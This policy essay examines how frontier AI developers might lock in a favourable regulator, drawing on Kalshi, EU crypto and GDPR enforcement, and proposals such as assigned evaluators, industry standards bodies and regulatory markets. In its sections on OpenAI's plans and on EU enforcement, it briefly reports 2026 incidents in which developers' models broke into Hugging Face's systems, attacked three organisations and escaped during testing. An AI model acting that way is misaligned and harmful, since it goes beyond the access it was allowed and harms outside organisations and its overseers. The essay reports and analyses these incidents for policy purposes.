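A firm is best protected from other regulators when a statute clearly displaces them. The EU's crypto law expressly lets a firm licensed in one member state operate in the others, so France could threaten to refuse Maltese licences but would have found it hard to do so. Kalshi relies on a general definition that Congress wrote with Wall Street in mind, and has been in court since it started selling sports contracts nationwide.

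Even a clear statute doesn't protect a licensee if the legislature later changes it. In 2010 Congress abolished the thrift office and limited preemption for national banks. Critics think the OCC is now reviving the approach Congress limited (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). EU finance ministers agreed to move supervision of the largest crypto firms to ESMA less than two years after Malta authorised the first of them.

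An early choice of regulator is also more likely to last if no rival has standing to sue, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury. New York lost its suit over the OCC's fintech charter because it had no such injury, but the charter failed anyway. Anchorage's charter had been in place for more than five years when small banks sued the OCC, probably because stablecoins had by then become a threat to their deposits.

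Kalshi has attracted many more opponents. The outside parties that filed briefs in the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) included Nevada's attorney general, a Native American tribe and the advocacy group Better Markets. Flip Pidot, an executive at the prediction market PredictIt, thinks a federal agency opposed by a "supermajority of state attorneys general" can get the Supreme Court's attention, according to Grigera Naón's *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (2026). But rivals don't always object. UPS supported Wing's request for an exemption, and DraftKings entered the same business as Kalshi.

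Officials seem more reluctant than judges to restrict a product that customers depend on. The DEA keeps extending its waiver for remote prescribing, mainly to protect patients already in treatment. No company chose that waiver, but a licensed company with millions of users could expect similar caution from its regulator. Kalshi's rapid growth, by contrast, did not sway the Ninth Circuit.

A regulator that gains from a licensee may go to court on its behalf, and the gain can be jurisdiction instead of fees. The CFTC has sued several states, and in October it proposed rules affirming that prediction markets are outside state authority, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. But the CFTC was fighting Kalshi in court two years earlier, and a later chairman could change its position again.

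An early choice of regulator is also more likely to last if there is no visible disaster, though one firm's failure often doesn't undo the choice for the rest of the industry. FTX's collapse ended its own arrangements with regulators, but the crypto industry still hoped for a larger role for the CFTC. The 2008 crisis did lead to the abolition of a regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, perhaps because several of the largest banks it supervised failed in the same year and it was hard to blame only the banks.

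Eight cases are too few to rank these conditions with confidence. The statute probably matters most, because the other four mostly give the company more time, although that can be enough.

### Where frontier AI developers stand

The developers' testing agreements with the US government do not override any law, so the developers have nothing to lock in yet. They would need a federal statute, and three features of their industry could help them get a favourable one.

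There are only about five leading AI developers, so they can agree on a position quickly. They also hold most of the expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where innovation is fast, firms know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It gives AI tools as a prime example. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the companies that have it, and those companies have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's June plan relied on this kind of help from companies for measuring self-improving AI.

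The rules are also still being written. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a law could meet the most important condition in a single vote, but by December the three leading proposals in Congress all left stronger state laws in place.

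Existing state laws are the main obstacle for AI developers. Kalshi's experience suggests that states fight hard to keep powers they already use, and California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws with officials to enforce them.

In Europe, developers have no equivalent of Malta to choose, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Moving abroad doesn't help much either. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the part of the EU's AI Act that covers companies outside the EU if their systems' output is meant to be used in the EU. The paper also points to a possible gap, since a company could put a human decision-maker between the AI and the final result, then argue that the result is no longer the AI's. That might reduce the company's duties, but it would not give it a different regulator.

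The incidents of 2026 have also made a quiet arrangement harder. They caused far smaller losses than those at FTX, but OpenAI asked California for wider rules within a month of its models breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

A developer can't count on its chosen regulator staying the same. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the conversion of the US safety institute into CAISI as evidence that a government's goals may not stay aligned with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements with the institute less than a year before the change.

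Fast technical change soon makes early terms outdated, but this weakens an early arrangement only if somebody has the power to revise it. UPS had to ask the FAA to let radar replace its observers, and OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training when the law was less than a year old. Outdated terms can also suit the licensee, as when Kalshi used its 2020 licence years later to sell sports contracts. Under Anthropic's October draft, developers might likewise have outgrown rules that only Congress could update.

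A single licence that shuts out both the states and the EU therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. Congress is more likely to pass a law that leaves room for the states but relies on tests, definitions and reporting forms that today's developers helped to write. Later companies would have to meet those standards, and that could matter more than the choice of regulator.

### Callander's race between officials and industry

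In *Regulating AI*, a chapter written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) explains how such standards could become permanent. Callander and another economist also developed the model of incumbents' advice to regulators.

The argument starts from the assumption that society discovers most of a technology's harms only by using it, so officials learn what to regulate as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to block the rules officials have just learned they need. That power depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, where those voters live, how popular the industry is and how much money it has. As a warning, Callander cites crypto, whose firms together became the largest political donor in the 2024 US elections.

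A made-up case shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose officials understand a technology's harms only once 400 million people use it, but the industry can block new rules once it has 300 million users. Whether the industry takes three years to grow or ten, it can block rules before officials understand the harms, because they learn only from its growth. Slowing the industry would help only if officials could learn in other ways, such as laboratory tests or compulsory incident reports. AI developers' own tests already reveal some dangers before release, so Callander's assumption is probably too pessimistic for AI, though not by much if developers don't share the results.

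In Callander's second step, the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Newcomers who expect this will copy that approach instead of trying a better one. For example, a law might require 30 days of tests on a finished model before release. That would suit companies that release a new model every few months, but a newcomer whose model kept learning from its users would never have a finished model to submit. Investors might stop funding that kind of model before anyone knew whether it was safer.

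Callander's view that this form of lock-in has no redeeming features seems too strong. Companies value Delaware's law partly because everyone already knows it, and a shared testing standard could have the same benefit even if an incumbent wrote it. The early approach might also happen to be safe, but regulators could not easily find out, because nobody would have built the alternatives.

The record since 2023 fits the model only in part. OpenAI was a first mover in both the market and politics, yet it has not got the federal agency it asked for, and the leading bills in Congress became stronger as the industry grew. One reason may be that developers disagree. Anthropic supported SB 53 when OpenAI did not, and the two companies took opposite positions on state law in June 2026. Callander's best case is an industry politically divided in this way, which gives rival firms reasons to tell officials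 what they know. AI leaders' wide support in July for an industry-funded standards body suggests that the division may not last.

### The game between governments and firms

Callander describes one government facing one industry. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, add other governments, which changes the prediction. In the simplest version of their model, events follow three steps:

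1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology within its own borders.
2. Companies comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers at home.
3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover activity abroad.

Companies can easily move digital products between jurisdictions. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more forgiving, and offered the service in Europe too. Governments can respond by extending the reach of their laws. After a court ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever they store it.

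In the full model, companies can influence foreign governments by sharing the gains from moving, usually as jobs and exports. The host country then has a reason to keep its rules light, while other countries bear much of the harm. The model's example is Ireland, and in a shorter ProMarket article Lancieri and colleagues even write that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator. Malta's position in crypto is similar, though nobody has shown that its regulator was captured.

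What happens next depends on how far countries disagree and how much companies lose by making a different product for each market:

| Outcome | When it is likely |
|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries tolerate some evasion, and adapting products is cheap |
| Harmonised rules | Separate rules are costly, and countries want similar things |
| One country's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | Companies prefer a single product and adopt the strictest rules everywhere |
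| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments see leadership in AI as too important to let others write the rules. On this view, a developer might secure a favourable regulator in one country, but that choice would not carry over to other countries. The dispute over Malta's crypto licences partly supports this prediction, since it led EU ministers to agree on a central supervisor for the biggest firms. They cooperated because their countries already shared a law and a market, but the United States and the EU share neither for AI.

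The EU wrote the AI Act to reach companies abroad from the start, in effect skipping to the third step. Lancieri and colleagues note that companies still have a reason to train models outside the EU. The act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done elsewhere. Companies could also withhold products from Europe, as Apple and Meta did with some AI models.

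Events have mostly matched the model's predictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of other countries. The model explains events inside the United States less well. Lancieri and colleagues cited the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws as a sign that Washington was siding with industry, but the Senate removed the freeze almost unanimously. In June 2026 the administration that had promised light regulation used export controls against Anthropic's best models. Regulators within one country can have different goals, and national security officials may not share commerce officials' wish to please developers.

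The models are compatible in that a developer could win lasting influence over American standards, as Callander fears, while the EU and others went on applying their own. But Callander expects later companies to copy the incumbents' technology, while Lancieri and colleagues expect products to differ more from one country to the next. A new American developer that built to the incumbents' standards at home and kept its best model out of Europe would fit both predictions.

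### Whether the developers mean it

Both models assume that companies pursue their commercial interests. But some people who build AI think it is dangerous, and they may ask for oversight because they want someone to check their work. Altman's 2023 proposal is hard to explain as a search for a lenient regulator, since the agency could have revoked OpenAI's licence. The proposal might have kept rivals out, however, so it does not show whether his motive was commercial.

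The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that industry could capture AI safety regulation and steer the rules to its own advantage. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* criticizes large technology companies for trying to block all mandatory safeguards instead of improving them. These criticisms conflict, because a company that wanted safety rules as a barrier to rivals would not try to block them all. But each may be right about some companies, or about the same company in different years.

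A request for oversight is poor evidence by itself that a company is worried, because a calculating company might make the same request. If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of worried companies and 80 per cent of calculating ones would ask for government testing, someone who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely should put the chance that a company asking for it is worried at about 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of worried companies but only 15 per cent of calculating ones would accept a regulator with the power to refuse a release, the chance that a company accepting one is worried would be 80 per cent. A request is better evidence of worry when granting it would restrict the company more, because a calculating company is then less likely to make it.

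Four kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

- **Power to refuse.** OpenAI's 2023 proposal included it, but its later requests relied on evaluators that could not block a model.
- **Coverage of the company's own conduct.** *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has promoted AI rules that apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision. That wording could leave its own systems out. OpenAI's August 2026 request does better, since it responded to a failure by OpenAI's own models, although its definition of an incident was narrow.
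- **Consistency in private.** Anthropic's confidential draft was weaker than its public framework on most questions of enforcement.
- **Voluntary action.** A company that thinks a safeguard is necessary should adopt it whether or not the law requires it. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if California refused to change the law.

The desire for a single federal regulator is harder to interpret. A sincere company could want one because state rules conflict or because some tests need classified knowledge. But the need for federal testing doesn't explain why states should lose the power to require incident reports, which Anthropic's draft would have taken away.

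The new Congress will provide a better test in 2027 if it takes up any of the three leading bills. Each would add a federal regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer that backed one as written would accept more supervisors than it has now. A company that only wanted to choose its regulator would have little reason to back one.

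## Rules that make it harder to choose a lenient regulator

Legislators can make the choice of regulator matter less without knowing why a company prefers one. Some industries already have such rules, including limits on switching bank charters, alternating examiners, and the requirement that doctors be licensed where the patient is. The EU also plans to move the largest crypto firms to ESMA. Six broader designs are available for AI, and governments have already tried most of them in other fields.

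### One central supervisor

A company cannot choose a lenient regulator if only one regulator can supervise it. The EU adopted this arrangement for general-purpose AI after a looser one for personal data led to years of disputes.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company that handles personal data across borders deals mainly with a lead regulator, in the country of its main European office. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* describes how a disputed case proceeds:

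1. The lead regulator investigates and drafts a decision.
2. It sends the draft to the regulators of the other countries concerned, which can object.
3. If they can't agree, the lead regulator refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit.
4. The board issues a binding decision, which the lead regulator has to carry out.

Meta, Google and TikTok run their European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Other regulators often thought it too lenient. In a case about what WhatsApp told users about their data, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the European Data Protection Board made it impose €225 million, according to ByrneWallace Shields' *CJEU ruling on challenging EDPB decisions* (2026).

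Regulators also disagreed about the law itself. In 2018 users in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained, through the campaign group NOYB, about advertising based on their behaviour on Meta's services. The Irish commission concluded that Meta could rely on its contract with users instead of their consent. Ten other regulators objected, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. The board ruled against Ireland's view in December 2022, more than four years after the complaints, and Ireland then fined Meta.

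By May 2023 Ireland had finished only eight big investigations under the law, and the board had overruled 67 per cent of its decisions in such cases, according to ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023). The ICCL is an Irish civil liberties group that campaigns for tougher enforcement. With so few cases, one more or fewer would change the percentage a lot. Other European regulators often avoided heavy penalties too. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) reports that 63 per cent of the 160 enforcement measures regulators across Europe had taken by late 2022 were only reprimands.

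Ireland has since imposed fines worth more than €652 million in 2024, according to A&L Goodbody's *Data protection*. But several of its biggest earlier fines followed rulings by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Legal 500's *The EDPB Flexes Its Muscles* lists four against Meta's services between December 2022 and May 2023, worth more than €1.5 billion together. Ireland had proposed no fine in the largest case, which was about sending Europeans' data to the United States. The EDPB lists the €1.2 billion fine in that case as the result of its own decision.

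The board could correct Ireland's drafts, but it mostly had to wait for Ireland to write them. In 2022 it also told Ireland to investigate matters that the drafts had left out. Ireland sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025 (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board*, 2025). McCann FitzGerald's lawyers note that, under the board's own guidelines, it can order a wider investigation only if the case began with a complaint. A reluctant regulator could therefore keep control of a case's scope by starting it on its own initiative.

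Companies can also delay enforcement by going to court. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice allowed WhatsApp to challenge the board directly, and sent the dispute over its 2021 fine back to the lower court. A new regulation sets deadlines for lead regulators, but only for cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*), almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

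The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 moved most supervision of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, from their home countries to the European Commission. The Commission isn't always quick either. It took almost two years to fine the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision but, unlike American banks, can't switch to another supervisor and pay that one instead.

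| EU law | Who supervises a large company with its main EU office in Dublin | Would moving to another EU country change that? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (personal data) | Ireland, subject to other regulators' objections | Yes |
| MiCA (crypto) | Ireland, with a passport for the rest of the EU | Yes |
| Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | Mainly the Commission | Not for the main duties |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | The Commission | No |

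The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first use of this power in October, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

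On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

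The AI Act may not cover the incidents, however, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. Central supervision settled which authority would investigate, but if the exemption applies, the developers avoided the rules without having to choose a regulator.

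Having a single supervisor also concentrates outside pressure on it. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose president has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. A single supervisor also may not be strict. The single federal regulator in Anthropic's October draft would have been weak.

### A federal floor that states can exceed

Under a federal floor, a company can still seek federal approval early, but it must also follow any stricter state laws. In practice, the choice between a floor and a ceiling is rarely clear-cut. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress dealt with earlier technologies and found that it rarely took over regulation of a whole field from the states.

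| Subject | What Congress did | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions (1967) | Overrode state rules with national ones | California alone could ask for a waiver to go further |
| Airlines (1978) | Barred state rules on prices, routes and services, and cut federal ones | Regulate airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, among other things |
| Nutrition labels (1990) | Set tough national rules | Enforce the rules but not change them |
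| Labels on genetically modified food (2016) | Replaced Vermont's rule with a much weaker one | No labelling rules of their own |

California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Manufacturers then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits too. They could accept two standards but not more. The waiver let California keep tightening its standard, but that waiver depends on federal goodwill. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the waivers behind the state's electric-car rules, and California sued.

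The Vermont case shows a risk of ceilings. Congress replaced the only state rule in force with a far weaker one less than a month after the state rule took effect. Consumers may not have lost much, because most experts thought genetically modified food posed no extra risk. Replacing a state rule that quickly would matter more if the rule required companies to report dangerous incidents.

The law on nutrition labels may be the most useful model for AI, because it separated writing the rules from enforcing them. Food companies got the uniform label they wanted, but state officials could still sue them for breaking the labeling rules. If AI developers had to follow one set of national rules that all fifty states could enforce, they would gain little from a lenient federal agency.

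Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of AI models, which is a national industry, and for risks to national security. They wrote in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws had not happened. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier AI laws, but these take much the same approach. The burden of leaving them in place is therefore mainly repeated paperwork, although that burden would grow if states began to require different tests.

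In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposes a narrower compromise. Bullock accepts that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, but wants Congress to override state laws only where it has put federal rules in their place. A federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for instance, would override only state laws on that subject. Bullock compares AI to electricity, which went through decades of municipal, state and federal rules. Nobody could have guessed a few years after its invention who should license electricians and who should regulate sales between states.

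The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to pass laws in a field unless it also regulates the private companies there. This is little protection against a federal ceiling on state law, because a weak federal rule might meet the requirement.

### Evaluators that a public body assigns

A developer that can't choose its regulator may still be able to choose the firm that tests its models. Credit ratings are the standard example of the risk. Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell securities backed by home loans hired and paid the agency that rated them, and could take its next deal to a rival if it disliked the rating. Agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, add in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors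 and had no formal government oversight.

In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment to have a public board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted an assignment system, so issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. The researchers also had some readings rechecked. Auditors in this group reported far more truthfully, and the factories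 then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

Suppose there are five licensed evaluators of AI models. Four would find a certain dangerous flaw 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth only 20 per cent. A developer that knows this and wants a quick approval will hire the fifth, so the chance of catching the flaw is 20 per cent. If an agency picks the evaluator at random, the chance rises to 68 per cent. Random assignment also removes the incentive to be lenient, since leniency no longer brings in customers.

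For AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and CAISI could assign the evaluators and retest a sample of models itself. The pool of evaluators is still small, and a random draw may pick one who knows little about a subject such as biological weapons. Assigned evaluators would also need a legal right to see the models, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator could otherwise show the evaluator less. Today, developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

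### Permissions that expire or depend on results

An early licence lasts partly because undoing it takes effort. An expiry date shifts that effort to the people who want to keep it. If any contested AI law has a one in five chance of getting through a given Congress, a permanent ceiling on state laws has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next Congress. A ceiling that expires during that Congress has only a 20 per cent chance, because renewing it requires a new law.

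Temporary rules are often easy to renew, because once people rely on one, the official who lets it lapse gets blamed for the disruption. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The DEA has also kept extending its waiver for remote prescribing.

The length of the term matters too. Dean Ball has proposed a federal transparency law that would displace four narrow categories of state AI law for three years. Bullock prefers two years, noting that the public had never used ChatGPT three years earlier. A shorter term would give Congress more recent evidence, but companies would have less time to recover the cost of complying with rules that might soon change.

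Permissions can also depend on results, as they do in Utah's AI pilots and did for UPS's drones. Both arrangements give companies more freedom as evidence accumulates. For AI models, duties would probably have to increase with capability instead. A developer might at first only have to publish a safety framework, then need outside testing once a model can help with cyberattacks. It would matter who measured the capability, because a developer that measures its own models can influence when the stricter duties begin.

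*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a lighter permission that would be easier to withdraw. Developers would join a national registry by telling the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, how they tested the models and what risks they know about. They would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so suspending its registration would block its commercial sale.

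A company could hardly use such a registration to keep other regulators out, since nobody would have approved anything. The power to suspend is harder to design. After the export controls of June 2026, developers would want a court or an independent panel to review any suspension quickly.

### An industry-funded body with public governors

The FINRA-style standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed could leave developers with no other regulator to choose, but only once its reviews became a condition of selling in the United States. Until then, participation would be voluntary, and a developer that disliked a finding could leave. If five developers shared the costs equally, each departure would remove a fifth of the original budget.

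The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three writers include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, thinks such a body could work but lists five unresolved questions:

- Who controls the body if the companies fund it?
- Who protects its findings, which could reveal how to misuse a model and would make it a prime target for spies?
- Will foreign governments and the American public trust it?
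- Can it demand access to models, and can it hire people who know how to test them?
- How does anyone measure the danger of a model reliably when there is no settled science of testing?

FINRA limits industry control by having more public governors than industry ones. The proposal would also separate funding, to guard against "composition drift", in which the public governors' own interests shift until the board no longer puts the public first. Only funds from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. This is a stronger protection than a public majority alone, but someone has to supply the outside money every year, and a Congress that wanted a weaker body could cut it.

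FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee it set up found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. But the SEC had missed warnings about Stanford too, so a purely public regulator would not necessarily have done better. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues from past financial crises that self-regulation must not replace a broader regulatory framework for AI. FINRA doesn't replace that framework for brokers, who still answer to the SEC and state securities regulators, and an AI version would need the same limit.

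Constitutional law creates another problem. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, thinks there is a serious argument for letting private experts regulate, because government lacks the expertise and moves too slowly. But audited self-regulation has "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

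A private body may not exercise government power without an agency's supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that blocked a model without an agency's review would be open to the same challenge. It could advise an agency to block the model, but then officials whom the president can fire would make the decision.

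### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would keep the choice of regulator and try to make it harmless. In their model, private companies or nonprofits do the regulating, and governments regulate them:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators show that their methods achieve it, and the government licenses several of them.
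3. Every company in the industry must sign up with a licensed regulator and follow its requirements, but it can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Their main reason is that they doubt governments can invent methods of control as fast as companies improve AI, and they want investors to fund firms that will do so. In their example about biological weapons, a panel of experts would license companies that test models. An applicant would have to give the panel high confidence that a model could resist the best current attempts to extract help with making dangerous toxins.

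Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to achieve the same results to keep their licences. Companies could still choose the weakest regulator if the government didn't notice the weakness. For self-driving cars, the government probably would notice. If the limit is 10 accidents per million miles and a lax regulator's cars have 12, then over 100 million miles they will have about 1,200 accidents, when the limit allows 1,000. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

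There are no such statistics for AI catastrophes. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year under a careful regulator and 1 in 100 under a careless one. The careless regulator would have about a 95 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests directly, which takes expertise that it was not supposed to need under this model. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical staff.

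They propose several other safeguards, such as enforcing competition law, limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy to switch regulators. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose one another's cheating. But they concede that an industry with only two or three companies can't support a competitive market for regulators. Frontier AI, with about five leading developers, is hardly better. If three private regulators split those five as evenly as possible, a regulator that lost one would lose at least half of its customers, so it would find it hard to refuse a model.

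Hadfield and Clark also admit that the model cannot create political will. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the FAA relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work and had too little money to check it. After a disaster, legislators might instead take back control of the details, which could make companies less willing to cooperate with private regulators.

The international version has an advantage over the EU's crypto passport because each country would decide which private regulators to license. A company could serve several countries under one regulator only if all of them had licensed that regulator. A country could refuse a weak regulator without proving that a particular company had broken the law, which France would have to do under the passport to refuse a firm licensed in Malta. However, if countries agreed to recognise one another's approvals, the passport's problem would return.

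Anthropic's October draft bill adopted the idea of a regulatory market but left out most of the safeguards, including the revocable licences that Clark and Hadfield's article relies on.

### The case for leaving companies some choice

All of these designs have drawbacks. The most obvious is the cost of complying with duplicated rules, which falls hardest on small companies. If a second set of reports costs $2 million a year, that is a fifth of revenue for a start-up with $10 million in sales, but 0.4 per cent for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold. A legislature can avoid much of this harm by exempting small companies, as California did, though developers just above the threshold would still pay more than they would under one rulebook.

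A central supervisor can also be too strict, or captured. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, and note that critics say both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA slow innovation more than safety requires. A company that faces such an agency has no other regulator to turn to. Having a second regulator also makes mistakes easier for the public to see. Economists could measure how lenient state bank examiners were only because federal examiners rated the same banks.

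Defenders of early licensing can also argue that regulators learn from the companies they license, as the FAA did from UPS and Malta did from its first crypto firms. A government that refuses to license anyone until its rules are complete may write them with little evidence. But the FAA's permission for UPS did not override local law, so regulators can learn this way without one of them shutting out the others.

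But a company will seek such a licence only if it needs one. UPS needed the FAA's approval, but fintech lenders could operate without the OCC's charter, and none applied for it. American AI developers don't need a licence either, so a voluntary one would have to offer them something in return, and they have mostly asked for relief from state regulation. A law like the MONITOR Act would avoid that bargain by making approval compulsory.
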